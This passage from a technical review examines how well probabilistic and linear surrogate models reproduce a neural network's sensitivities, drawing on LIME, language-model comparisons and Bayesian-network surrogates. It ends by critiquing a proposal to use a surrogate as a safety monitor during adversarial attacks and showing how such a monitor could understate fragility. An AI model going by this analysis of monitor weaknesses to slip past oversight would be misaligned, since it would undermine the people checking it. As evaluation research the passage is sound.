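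The bound holds only if the surrogate and the network agree both before and after the step, and analysts usually measure only the agreement before it. In the earlier case where B does not respond to A, the surrogate is right about unperturbed images but wrong once A is forced to a new value, and only a perturbation experiment would reveal the error.

Poor prediction agreement also does not prove that the sensitivities are wrong. If the surrogate's probability is always 0.1 too high, the error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from another, so the surrogate's responses are exactly right.

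### When smoothness helps

The ripple does its damage by bending sharply. If the gap between surrogate and network can bend only gradually, close values do force the slopes to be close. Let d(x) = g(x) − f(x). Suppose d is never larger than e in size and its second derivative, the rate at which its slope changes, is never larger than M. Over a step of h in either direction, d follows its tangent line to within Mh²/2. Comparing the values at x + h and x − h gives

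|slope of d at x| ≤ e/h + Mh/2.

This holds for every h, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, h = √(2e/M). The result is

|slope of d| ≤ √(2eM).

With e = 0.01 and M = 2, the slopes differ by at most 0.2. Because of the square root, halving this bound requires predictions that are four times as close. The bound also holds for the ripple, whose second derivative reaches 1/e³. It gives a maximum slope of √2/e, compared with the true maximum of 1/e.

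The argument uses a step in each direction, so it holds for a feature that can take any real value. At the end of a feature's range, a step is possible in only one direction, and the same reasoning gives the weaker bound 2√(eM), provided the range is long enough for the step.

Many networks do not meet the smoothness condition. The activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero has a kink at zero, and a network built from such functions is made of linear pieces joined at edges. Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan note in *Second Glance* that the second derivatives of such a network are zero almost everywhere. This does not justify setting M to 0 and concluding that the slopes match exactly, because the slope jumps at each kink and no finite M holds along the whole line.

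Three such neurons can produce a tent that rises from 0 to 0.01 and falls back to 0 over a width of 0.001. Adding the tent to a network changes its output by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by 20 on each side of the tent. For kinked networks, an analyst who relies on closely matching predictions should therefore state a step size h and use the 2e/h bound. Bayesian networks with discretised features already work in steps between intervals, so they lose little from this restriction.

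*Second Glance* also illustrates the risk of differentiating a surrogate. To study how pairs of inputs interact, Shahid and colleagues trained a second network to predict the first network's slopes, then differentiated the second network and treated the results as the first network's second derivatives. The second network fitted the slopes well, with an R² of 0.91 on bank marketing data and 0.83 on income data.

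They compared the signs of the resulting interactions with those from SHAP, a popular attribution method, and found that 45.4% matched on the first dataset and 50.4% on the second. Random signs would match about half the time, so the comparison provides no evidence that the good fit carried over to the derivatives, although they take it as validation. The test is imperfect, though, because the SHAP values came from a different kind of model and measure interaction differently.

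### Shares of output variance

Some sensitivities depend on values across the whole range of inputs, and prediction agreement protects these better. The main example is the Sobol' index, which is the share of the output's variance due to one input. Panin (2019), in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, defines it for independent inputs as

Sᵢ = variance of (average output given xᵢ) / variance of output.

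If a network computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, where the inputs are independent and each has a variance of 1, the first input accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the output variance and the second for 0.8² = 64%. A surrogate that computes 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ reverses these shares. Its R² with the network is still 0.92, the same as in Eshbaugh's insurance example, so an R² that high does not guarantee that a surrogate will rank even two inputs in the right order of importance.

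This example is the worst case. If r is the correlation between the surrogate's outputs and the network's, no Sobol' index can be wrong by more than √(1 − r²). After subtracting their averages, the two sets of outputs can be treated as vectors separated by an angle whose cosine is r. An input's index is the squared cosine of the angle between an output vector and the set of all functions of that input alone. This angle differs between the two vectors by at most the angle separating them, so the squared cosine differs by at most the sine of that separation, which is √(1 − r²).

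In the example r is 0.96, so the bound is 0.28, which equals the gap between 0.36 and 0.64. An r² of 0.99 guarantees each share to within 0.10, and guaranteeing it to within 0.05 requires an r² of 0.9975. The bound does not assume smoothness, but it holds only if the analyst measures r over the same distribution of independent inputs that defines the shares.

A published bound uses more detailed information. *Confidence intervals for sensitivity indices using reduced-basis metamodels* (2011) starts with a surrogate that has a known error limit at every input. To estimate an input's share, the method draws pairs of inputs that have the same value of xᵢ but differ in everything else. The more closely the outputs in each pair follow each other, the larger the share. The method then uses the surrogate's outputs and their error limits to calculate a lower and an upper bound, and the estimate from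 the full model must lie between them:

lower bound ≤ full model's estimate ≤ upper bound.

Calculating the bounds requires no runs of the full model beyond those used to build the surrogate and its error limits. The bounds account for the surrogate's errors but not for sampling error in the estimate itself, and they can't be calculated if the surrogate is too inaccurate. The main obstacle to using them for neural networks is that they require an error limit at every input, which none of the surrogates fitted by counting can supply.

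Panin studies how quickly the error shrinks as the surrogate has more runs of the original model to learn from. For surrogates made of sine and cosine waves, fitted by least squares to n runs without noise, the expected squared error in an index falls at least in proportion to

(n / ln n)^(−2p/d),

where d is the number of inputs and p measures how smooth the function is (roughly, how many derivatives it has). A trained classifier gives the same output every time, so the absence of noise is realistic. With p = 2 and two inputs, halving the error takes about twice as many runs, apart from the slowly changing logarithm. With nine inputs it takes about 23 times as many, and with 100 inputs about 10¹⁵ times as many. These are rates at which a guarantee improves, so they do not say how large the error is for any particular surrogate.

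Correlation between hidden features is a further obstacle, because a surrogate can substitute one feature for another and still fit almost as well. If x₁ and x₂ in the example had a correlation of 0.95, the surrogate with the coefficients reversed would have an R² of 0.998. Its predictions would be almost perfect, but it would still be wrong about which feature has the larger effect when each is set separately.

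### Equal fit with different explanations

Burger found this kind of freedom in practice, in experiments on local surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complex one near a single input. LIME, a widely used tool, makes a local surrogate by generating variations on the input, recording the complex model's predictions for them, and fitting a linear model to those predictions, with more weight on nearby variations. Users read the linear model's coefficients as sensitivities.

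Burger trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) on census records to predict income, and chose 250 people whose predictions to explain. For each person, Burger fitted several local surrogates to slightly different samples of similar records. Burger left the records intact in one sample and shuffled some or all of the columns in others, which preserves each feature's values but breaks the relationships between features. Burger then compared every surrogate with the forest on 50 real records close to that person's.

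| How Burger made the sample | Squared disagreement with the forest | Cases in which the top feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Intact records | 0.0064 | (baseline) |
| Intact records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 20.4% |
| LIME's own sampling | 0.0172 | 90.0% |

The first five rows have almost the same prediction agreement, yet shuffling every column changed the most important feature for one person in five. Even a fresh draw from the same records changed it for one in twelve. None of these surrogates is necessarily wrong, since a linear model can summarise a curved function in more than one way. But a user who saw only the disagreement scores could not tell which explanation to choose. LIME's own sampling did worse on both measures, but it differed from the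 others in several ways, so the comparison does not show why.

A second experiment shows how an average can hide errors near the point being explained. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, and fitted local surrogates around 50 points near the boundary between them. The squared disagreement averaged 0.054 across the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the point being explained, where the skill score fell from 0.74 to 0.26. Only 4.3% of the test points were that close, so they had little influence on the overall average. At the point being explained, the surrogate's probability was wrong by 0.19 on average.

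The perturbations may be unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to five numerical features of the census records, 73% of the perturbed records broke a physical rule, usually because they had negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. For most people, capital gains and losses are both zero, and symmetrical noise makes at least one of them negative three times out of four. Agreement or disagreement on such records is weak evidence of how a model treats real people.

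### Eleven language models compared

The largest direct comparison of prediction agreement and response agreement concerns language models. Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of commercial models, so researchers often study open models and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its surrogates are other language models that were not fitted to the model they stand for and are far larger than any Bayesian network in the Liverpool work, so the exact figures do not transfer to fitted surrogates.

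The main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions, each with a short passage that contains the evidence. For each question, the researchers recorded a model's log-odds for "true" against "false". They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which gave 27,516 responses per model. For every pair of models, they calculated the squared correlation between the two models' log-odds (prediction agreement) and between their changes in log-odds (response agreement).

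Predictions agreed more closely than responses in all 55 pairs, with a median agreement of 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for responses. Repeating the experiment showed that the models' responses were stable enough to allow an agreement of at least 0.913, so measurement noise does not explain the difference. Shuffling the responses among deletions of the same kind with the same answers reduced agreement to 0.175, which means chance alone does not explain the 0.451.

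Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced response agreement to 0.168, while prediction agreement stayed at 0.719. This fits the rule that close predictions guarantee agreement on large effects before small ones, since deleting one word usually changes a prediction less than deleting a whole sentence. Three other sets of questions showed the same general pattern. Across all seven test settings, predictions agreed better than responses in 360 of 385 comparisons.

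Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each part of the text, and analysts sometimes treat similar attention patterns as a sign that two models work in the same way. Average attention patterns agreed closely among the open models, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only 0.2% of the variance in another model's responses. It explained about 20% of the variance in the size of the responses, ignoring direction, partly because deleting the question has a large effect and the question also attracts a lot of attention. Two models can therefore agree closely on an internal quantity that has little to do with how either model responds.

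### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is partly statistical. Suppose two models both give log-odds of about +5 when the answer is true and −5 when it is false, plus unrelated random variation with a standard deviation of 3. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the squared correlation across all questions would be about 0.54, but among questions with the same answer it would be zero. The overall figure would reflect only that both models usually get the answer right.

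Chlenski and colleagues checked for this effect by separating the questions according to their correct answers:

| Questions | Prediction agreement | Response agreement | Pairs in which predictions agreed better |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Answer is true, both models correct | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
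| Answer is false, both models correct | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

The gap nearly disappears once the answer is fixed, and it reverses when both models are also correct. Responses don't have the same problem because each is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, which cancels any shift shared by every question with that answer. The last two rows need some caution because keeping only questions that both models answer correctly removes cases where their log-odds have opposite signs, and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation.

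So the study shows that an overall prediction score can consist largely of agreement about the right answer, which any two competent models would share. It does not show that responses are always harder to match than predictions. The accuracy figures for the Liverpool surrogates, covered in a later section, may also largely reflect agreement about the right answer.

Pairs of models that agreed more on predictions also tended to agree more on responses, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the 55 pairs. An analyst choosing among several surrogates could reasonably start with the one whose predictions best match the network's, but would still need to measure how well its responses match.

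Response agreement was lower under a different perturbation. On 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another, the researchers replaced the general instructions at the start of the prompt with ten alternatives. The new instructions raised average prediction agreement from 0.385 to 0.480, but agreement on how each question's log-odds changed was only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction agreement of 0.84 but a response agreement of about 0.10. Two models that respond similarly to missing evidence may therefore respond quite differently to new instructions.

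### Where a surrogate's explanation can be trusted

Averages also hide large differences between questions. Chlenski and colleagues examined how well Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, could identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o. They ranked the BoolQ questions by how strongly Qwen's own answer depended on a single sentence. Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time in the top third and 47% of the time in the rest. Chance would give 29% in the top third, and choosing the sentence that shares the most words with the question would give 63%.

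Large effects in the surrogate were therefore a useful sign that its explanation would also apply to the target. Ranking questions by the surrogate's confidence, however, did not improve the match for any of the twelve pairs of surrogate and target that the researchers tried. A model can have high confidence in an answer that does not depend on any one sentence, in which case deleting sentences one at a time reveals little about either model.

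The method worked mainly for questions with the answer "true", where a single sentence often states the fact. It worked poorly when a target model was wrong and Qwen was right. In the top third of questions, the two models relied on the same sentence only 40% to 49% of the time in these cases, no better than on the other questions. When both gave the same wrong answer, they did so 66% to 80% of the time. A surrogate is therefore least helpful for investigating a failure when it does not fail in the same way.

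## What omitted dependencies and coarse intervals do to sensitivities

A surrogate's sensitivities can be wrong even when every table in it is exactly right. This happens when the surrogate omits a dependency, meaning that one feature influences another in the network but the surrogate has no arrow for that influence. The Liverpool surrogates have arrows only from each chosen layer to the next, so they probably omit many dependencies.

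### Why the order of the layers does not settle the arrows

Asiaee writes a small network as a chain, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), where H₁ and H₂ contain every activation in their layers. Arrows between successive layers are correct here because H₂ fully determines Y, so knowing H₁ as well would add nothing.

Berthier and colleagues start from this relationship between neurons and extend it to intervals of extracted features. Alshareef argues that arrows between the features of consecutive layers are enough to represent a network fully, because the networks have no connections that skip a layer. But this holds only for whole layers. The middle layer of the small MNIST network has 42 neurons, and the example Bayesian network reduces them to two features with two values each. Thousands of images share each of the four combinations but produce different activations in that layer, and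 those differences may carry information about early features that later layers use.

In the running example, suppose the middle layer consists of feature B and M, a copy of A, and the next layer uses both to compute C. If the analyst keeps B and discards M, the surrogate can't represent A's influence on C through M, even though no connection in the network skips a layer. Principal component analysis can easily discard M because M may vary little between images, even if it has large weights in the next layer.

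### The running example with a hidden route

The tables for A and B stay as they were, but C now depends on both A (through M) and B:

| A | B | Share of images | Probability that C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

An analyst who fits the chain A → B → C fills in C's table without looking at A:

P(C=1 | B=1) = (0.45 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.80

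P(C=1 | B=0) = (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05) / 0.45 = 0.10

These are the original entries, so the analyst ends up with the original surrogate. Each entry is the correct proportion of images, and the surrogate's P(C=1) of 0.485 is also correct.

Now set each feature in the network, assuming that whatever else affects C is unrelated to A and B. Setting A also changes M:

with A = 1: P(C=1) = 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86

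with A = 0: P(C=1) = 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.11

Setting B leaves A and M alone, and they equal 1 in half the images:

with B = 1: P(C=1) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.625

with B = 0: P(C=1) = 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.275

| Change | Response of C in the surrogate | Response of C in the network |
|---|---|---|
| A from 0 to 1 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| B from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the network, A has more than twice the effect of B, but the surrogate ranks B above A. The surrogate understates A's effect because it omits the path through M. It overstates B's effect because A equals 1 in 82% of the images with B = 1 and only 11% of those with B = 0, so the surrogate attributes much of M's effect to B.

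The recorded activations alone reveal the error about A. C equals 1 in 86% of the images with A = 1, but the surrogate predicts 73%. The error about B is harder to notice, because an analyst who compared only B and C would find the same 0.70 difference in the proportion of images with C = 1 between B = 1 and B = 0 in both the recordings and the surrogate.

Leonelli and colleagues prove that leaving out a parent cannot increase a table's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its rows. Here the diameter of C's table is 0.85 with both parents and 0.70 without A. The surrogate therefore understates how strongly C depends on its causes taken together, even though it overstates the effect of B. It also makes errors seem to shrink faster than they do as they propagate. An error of 0.1 in the surrogate's P(A=1) produces an error of 0.075 in P(C=1), while the chain implies an error of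 0.049.

### A small loss of fit

The information that the surrogate loses is the conditional mutual information between A and C given B, which measures how much A reveals about C to someone who already knows B. It is the average over images of

ln [P(C | A, B) / P(C | B)],

which comes to about 0.10 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, show that this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the one that ignores the arrow. On average, in the geometric sense, the surrogate gives an image about 9% less probability than it should. That seems a modest loss for a surrogate that ranks the two features in the wrong order.

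Janzing and colleagues distinguish ignoring an arrow from cutting it. Ignoring the arrow from A to C means leaving it out of the model and refitting the table for C, which assigns some of A's influence to B. Cutting the arrow means replacing the values C receives from A with random draws from A's overall distribution. They define an arrow's strength as the divergence between the original distribution and the one after cutting, and prove that the strength is at least as large as the information lost by ignoring the arrow. In this example the strength is 0.18 nats.

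The two measures differ more when one parent closely follows the other. If B matched A in 99% of images and C still followed the four-row table above, the lost information would fall to 0.008 nats and the surrogate would fit almost perfectly. The strength of the missing arrow would remain at 0.18. The surrogate's response of C to B would rise to 0.84 while the network's stayed at 0.35, so the sensitivity would get worse even though the fit improved. Features in successive layers may well follow each other closely when both track the same property of an image.

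Omitting dependencies within a layer causes a similar problem. The Liverpool surrogates treat the features of one layer as independent given the previous layer's features. Suppose that setting A to 1 switches on two middle features together in half of the images, and that C requires both. C then rises from 0 to 0.5, but a surrogate that treats the two features as independent predicts 0.25.

### Zeros that come from the arrows

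One result from Alshareef and colleagues looks like evidence against long-range influence. To measure how much each feature affects the others, they shifted one feature at a time in the training records, as they did for their importance scores, but then refitted all the tables to the altered records and measured the mean squared change in each table.

One study used a surrogate with two features in each of three layers. Shifting a first-layer feature changed the second-layer tables by 0.0078 to 0.0087, and shifting a second-layer feature changed the third-layer tables by 0.0081 to 0.0114. But shifting a first-layer feature changed the third-layer tables by exactly zero, which the study calls "surprising". Alshareef's thesis reports the same zeros and attributes them to the structure of the neural network, in which each layer influences only the next.

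The zeros come from the procedure. In the running example, shifting A flips its recorded value for every image. When the analyst refits the tables, the two rows of B's table swap places. C's table stays the same because the analyst fills it by counting values of B and C, and the records of both are unchanged. The measured effect of A on C is therefore zero, although the surrogate's own response is 0.49 and the network's is 0.75. Replacing A's records with random numbers or using a different neural network would also give zero.

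The non-zero results don't measure effects on later features either. Shifting the records of B doesn't change any image's value of C. C's table changes only because the images move to different rows, so the size of the change reflects how closely B and C are associated.

In any Bayesian network, the arrows alone make some sensitivities zero. Such a zero restates an assumption the analyst made when drawing the arrows. *d-Separation* (2013) gives an efficient algorithm that finds every independence the arrows imply, using only the graph. It can also show whether an answer could depend on a particular variable or probability table. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that in an ordinary layered neural network, by contrast, intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream.

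The label-change weights in Alshareef's thesis have the same weakness. Early features scored zero when they had no arrow to the label, which the thesis treats as consistent with the zeros in the tables. When every feature had such an arrow, the four features from the two earlier layers received 56% of the total weight for MNIST and 59% for CIFAR-10. For the same neural network, whether these features receive no weight or more than half of it therefore depends only on the choice of arrows.

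A zero sensitivity can also come from averaging. Suppose C is 1 exactly when B differs from a discarded feature, and that feature is 1 in half the images whatever the value of B. C's table then has 0.5 in both rows, so the surrogate's response to B is zero. The network's average response is also zero, even though changing B flips C in every image. Counting how many decisions a feature can change requires either keeping the other feature or running the network.

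### What intervals hide and exaggerate

Dividing a feature into intervals discards information even when the analyst keeps the right features. Suppose a feature x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of a label equals x. If the surrogate splits x at 0.5, it stores the average probability in each half, 0.25 and 0.75.

| Change in x | Effect in the network | Effect in the surrogate |
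|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The surrogate misses a large change within an interval, exaggerates a tiny change across a boundary, and understates the effect of moving across the whole range. With ten equal intervals, crossing a boundary always changes the surrogate's output by 0.10, and moving across the whole range changes it by 0.90.

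More intervals help less when the cuts are in the wrong places. If the label appears only when x is between 0.4 and 0.6, a cut at 0.5 splits that region in half. Both intervals then give the label a probability of 0.2, so x seems to have no effect. Cuts at 0.4 and 0.6 would recover the full effect, while three intervals of equal width would recover 60% of it.

The choice of cut points also matters in a real Bayesian network. In the survey of Italian firms that Leonelli and colleagues analysed, a firm's main market can be regional, national or international. The table for whether the firm has public contracts has a diameter of 0.344. Merging the regional and national levels reduces it to 0.111, and merging national and international reduces it to 0.186. Leonelli and colleagues merge levels by simple averaging of their rows, which can never increase the diameter and so can never make the dependence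 look stronger.

The choice of intervals also changes the size of a one-interval shift, the perturbation used in the Liverpool method. If a feature has a bell-shaped distribution and its recorded values run from −4 to 4 standard deviations, five equal-width intervals are each 1.6 standard deviations wide. If the five intervals instead hold equal numbers of images, the typical values of neighbouring intervals are only 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations apart. So it is unsurprising that the choice of intervals affected which attacks Alshareef and colleagues could detect.

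*Testing Mechanisms* (2024) develops tests of whether a treatment works through a particular intermediate variable. The tests remain valid after dividing that variable into bins if changes within a bin do not affect the outcome, which the paper calls "a strong assumption if taken literally". A weaker version allows such changes to affect the outcome for at most a stated fraction of people. For a neural network, an analyst could measure the corresponding fraction by replacing a feature's value with another from the same interval and counting how often the output changes.

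### Dependencies created by the cuts

Coarse intervals can create an apparent direct dependency between two variables that the network connects only through a third. Suppose B is an exact copy of A, both are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability that C = 1 equals B. A then influences C only through B. But if B is cut at 0.5, knowing that it is in the upper half doesn't give its exact value, so A still helps predict C. C equals 1 in 62.5% of the images with A between 0.5 and 0.75, and in 87.5% of those with A above 0.75. The discretised data therefore suggest a direct arrow from A to C.

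This complicates checking for missing arrows by testing whether A and C are independent given B. A common statistic for tables of counts is G², which is twice the number of images multiplied by the estimated lost information. In the running example with the hidden route, 100 images would give a G² of about 19, well above the 6.0 threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the test would detect the omitted dependency. With copied features and coarse intervals, the test would also indicate a direct dependency that disappears when B is measured exactly.

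The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that testing discretised variables changes the hypothesis, because independence between intervals is not the same as independence between the original values. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) tries to recover the original relationship from the intervals by assuming that the continuous variables are Gaussian. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loss of information from reducing every variable to two values. These methods are for researchers who have only the intervals, whereas someone studying a neural network has the original activations and can test those before dividing them into intervals.

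### The price of a more detailed surrogate

An analyst can add arrows, keep more features or use finer intervals, but each of these makes the tables larger. For example, three parents with five intervals each give a table 5³ = 125 rows. The figures below are for one third-layer feature, with 20,000 images for fitting.

| Features per layer | Intervals | Parents | Rows | Average images per row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
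| 3 | 5 | Second layer | 125 | 160 |
| 3 | 5 | Second layer and one first-layer feature | 625 | 32 |
| 3 | 5 | Both earlier layers | 15,625 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 5 | Second layer | 3,125 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 10 | Second layer | 1,000 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | Both earlier layers | 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

In the last case, at least 98% of the rows are empty. Adding an omitted dependency to the surrogate can therefore introduce sampling errors that are as harmful as the omission. *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018) also warns that a Bayesian network can grow exponentially as modellers add variables, relationships or states.

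Alshareef reached this limit when connecting the label to every feature. The largest surrogate had nine features with four intervals each, so the label's table had 4⁹ = 262,144 rows, and anything larger needed too much computation for an ordinary processor. On CIFAR-10, the extra detail raised accuracy from 39.6% with six features and three intervals to 63.0% with nine features and four intervals, compared with 81.0% for the neural network. The coarser surrogates had clearly discarded relevant information, but the larger surrogate's higher accuracy doesn't show that it responds to changes as the network does.

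Adding only the arrows that matter keeps the tables smaller. Leonelli and colleagues use a measure of arrow strength that can help choose them, the largest effect of one parent while the others stay fixed. In the full table for C, the arrow from A has a strength of 0.55 and the arrow from B has 0.40. They also describe earlier methods, such as refitting the graph to resampled data to see which arrows keep appearing, or calculating how removing an arrow changes the answers. Much of this work on sensitivity to structure aims to simplify a model that already contains the arrow. To judge a missing arrow, the analyst first has to fit a larger table that includes it. Testing one extra parent at a time limits the table's size, leaving about 32 images per row in the example above.

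Choi and colleagues point out that if the evidence fixes a parent's value, the modeller can delete the arrow from that parent to its child without changing the answers, provided the child's table changes to match. An analyst who cares only about images with A = 1 could drop the arrow from A to C and give C the entries 0.90 and 0.50. C's response to B would then be 0.40, which is correct for those images.

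### Finding missing arrows by experiment

In the running example, adding an arrow from A to C and refitting C's table gives the correct responses, 0.75 and 0.35. But the recorded data can't show that the arrow should start at A. Suppose the early layer also contains a feature D that equals A in every image, and that M copies D instead of A. The recordings of A, B and C would be identical. Setting A alone would then affect C only through B, and the response would be 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.245. The original surrogate predicts 0.49 and the one with the extra arrow predicts 0.75, so adding the arrow roughly doubles the error.

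More recordings wouldn't help, even if they included D, because A and D never differ. Janzing and colleagues point out that we can't learn from data without interventions how a variable responds to combinations of causes that never occur, even when the correct graph is known. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models, where researchers find features by observing which activations accompany a behaviour, then use those features to intervene.

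To tell the two cases apart, the analyst can hold B at its recorded value in each image, set A to 0 and then to 1, and compare the results for C. The proportion of images with C = 1 changes by about 0.51 if M copies A and doesn't change if M copies D, in which case the analyst should not add an arrow from A. Fifty images would be enough to distinguish these results. B must stay at its exact activation value, because if only its interval were fixed, A could still affect C by changing B within that interval.

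A surrogate with three features in each of three layers has nine possible arrows from the first layer to the third, few enough to test separately. For larger surrogates, an analyst has to choose which experiments to run. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work on this problem, including methods for learning graphs from interventions and for designing experiments on a fixed budget. These methods can help with the choice, but a graph over a few extracted features may still leave out routes through the rest of the network.

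Gradients offer a way to include those routes without drawing them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* estimates the average effect of a small edit as

average over prompts of [edit to the activations × gradient of the output],

where the product is a sum over all the activations that the edit changes. The gradient comes from the network itself, so it includes every later route from the edited activations to the output, whether or not the surrogate has an arrow for it. An analyst could compare these estimates with the surrogate's responses and run full experiments where they disagree most. The estimate is reliable only for edits small enough that the gradient hardly changes, and moving a feature from one coarse interval to the next may be too large an edit.

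## Cases in which a surrogate gave a false picture of safety

None of the studies discussed here documents a case in which a surrogate caused a wrong decision about a deployed system. One case involves a contested public conclusion about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The surrogate was a logistic regression, which produces probabilities, but COMPAS is not a neural network. The other cases are experiments in which a surrogate would have misled anyone who relied on it alone. Two of them involve probabilistic surrogates of neural networks: the Liverpool Bayesian networks under attack, and the braking models whose plain estimates never matched the simulated safety rate.

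The lack of reported cases from deployed systems is only weak evidence that surrogates are safe to rely on. Organisations rarely publish the analysis behind a decision to release a system, and after an accident investigators would look first at the system itself, not at a surrogate studied in its place.

### Attack tests on the Liverpool surrogates

Alshareef added a label to the Bayesian network surrogate and compared how well it and the neural network classified attacked images. As in the detection tests, the attacks targeted the neural network, and the surrogate's features for each altered image came from the neural network's activations. The table gives the percentage of correct labels when the label depends on every feature. The averages and losses are calculated from the thesis's figures for each attack, though its text gives slightly different averages.

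| Model | Clean images | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST neural network | 99.38 | 92.67 | 91.87 | 89.39 | 91.3 | 8 |
| Surrogate, 9 features, 4 intervals | 93.08 | 84.51 | 87.32 | 87.60 | 86.5 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 neural network | 81.04 | 22.02 | 19.80 | 22.95 | 21.6 | 59 |
| Surrogate, 6 features, 3 intervals | 39.59 | 23.87 | 28.47 | 29.14 | 27.2 | 12 |
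| Surrogate, 6 features, 4 intervals | 49.16 | 24.55 | 30.04 | 33.26 | 29.3 | 20 |
| Surrogate, 9 features, 3 intervals | 51.92 | 27.10 | 35.46 | 38.22 | 33.6 | 18 |
| Surrogate, 9 features, 4 intervals | 63.02 | 30.50 | 39.07 | 40.25 | 36.6 | 26 |

Alshareef concludes that the Bayesian network is more robust than the neural network and could serve as a safety monitor while the neural network is under attack. But this difference in robustness also means that an analyst who used the surrogate to judge the neural network's fragility would underestimate it. On CIFAR-10, the underestimate would be more than half, because the attacks lowered the neural network's accuracy by 59 points and the largest surrogate's by only 26.

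The difference is unsurprising because the attacks searched for pixel changes that would alter the neural network's label, not for changes that would move a feature into a different interval. Each feature has only four intervals, so its value can change a lot without affecting the surrogate. Alshareef also filled the label's table with the true labels of the training images, not the labels the neural network gave them, so the surrogate estimates the correct label from the network's hidden features. When an attack makes the network mislabel an image but leaves those features mostly intact, the surrogate can still give the correct label and therefore disagree with the network it is supposed to represent.

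The thesis treats a smaller gap between clean and attacked accuracy as a point in the surrogate's favour, but the crudest CIFAR-10 surrogate has the smallest gap. A model that gave every image the same label would have no gap, because it would score about 10% both before and after an attack.

In another experiment, Alshareef connected the label only to the features of the deepest of the chosen layers, divided each feature into five intervals, and used only FGSM for the attacks.

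| Model | MNIST clean | MNIST attacked | Points lost | Fashion-MNIST clean | Fashion-MNIST attacked | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 97.78 | 60.45 | 37 | 89.03 | 45.13 | 44 |
| Surrogate, 3 features per layer | 82.91 | 56.70 | 26 | 71.49 | 44.34 | 27 |
| Surrogate, 4 features per layer | 91.66 | 61.53 | 30 | 78.16 | 46.65 | 32 |
| Surrogate, 5 features per layer | 97.67 | 63.83 | 34 | 87.98 | 47.89 | 40 |

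Here the largest surrogates follow the neural network closely, both on clean images and under attack. On both datasets, as the surrogate's clean accuracy rises, its loss approaches the neural network's. Alshareef similarly warns that a more complex Bayesian network may lose robustness because it "will behave more and more like a DNN". If so, much of the apparent robustness comes from what the surrogate leaves out. The results don't show why these surrogates did so much better than the CIFAR-10 ones, because the images, the classifiers and the arrows to the label all differed.

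Even the closest match in the table is between overall accuracies, which don't show how often the two models give the same label to the same image. On clean MNIST images, where their accuracies are 97.78% and 97.67%, the models must agree at least 95% of the time because each makes so few errors. Under attack, where their accuracies are 60.45% and 63.83%, they could agree on anywhere from 24% to 97% of the images.

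The proposal to use the surrogate as a monitor has the same gap. A simple monitor would raise an alarm whenever the surrogate and the neural network gave different labels. On clean CIFAR-10 images, their accuracies of 81.04% and 63.02% imply that they differ on between 18% and 56% of images. Under attack, the averages imply only that they differ on at least 15%. The published figures therefore don't show whether alarms would be more frequent during an attack.

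Alshareef argues that the surrogate would be hard to attack, because dividing features into intervals leaves an attacker without useful gradients. The thesis doesn't test this, and the Liverpool group's own test generator already searches for small image changes that push a feature into a chosen interval.

The analyst already has both models' labels for every attacked image. Counting how often they match, separately for images the neural network gets right and wrong, would expose the false picture without new runs. Filling the label's table with the neural network's own outputs would also make the surrogate a model of the network's decisions.

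### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

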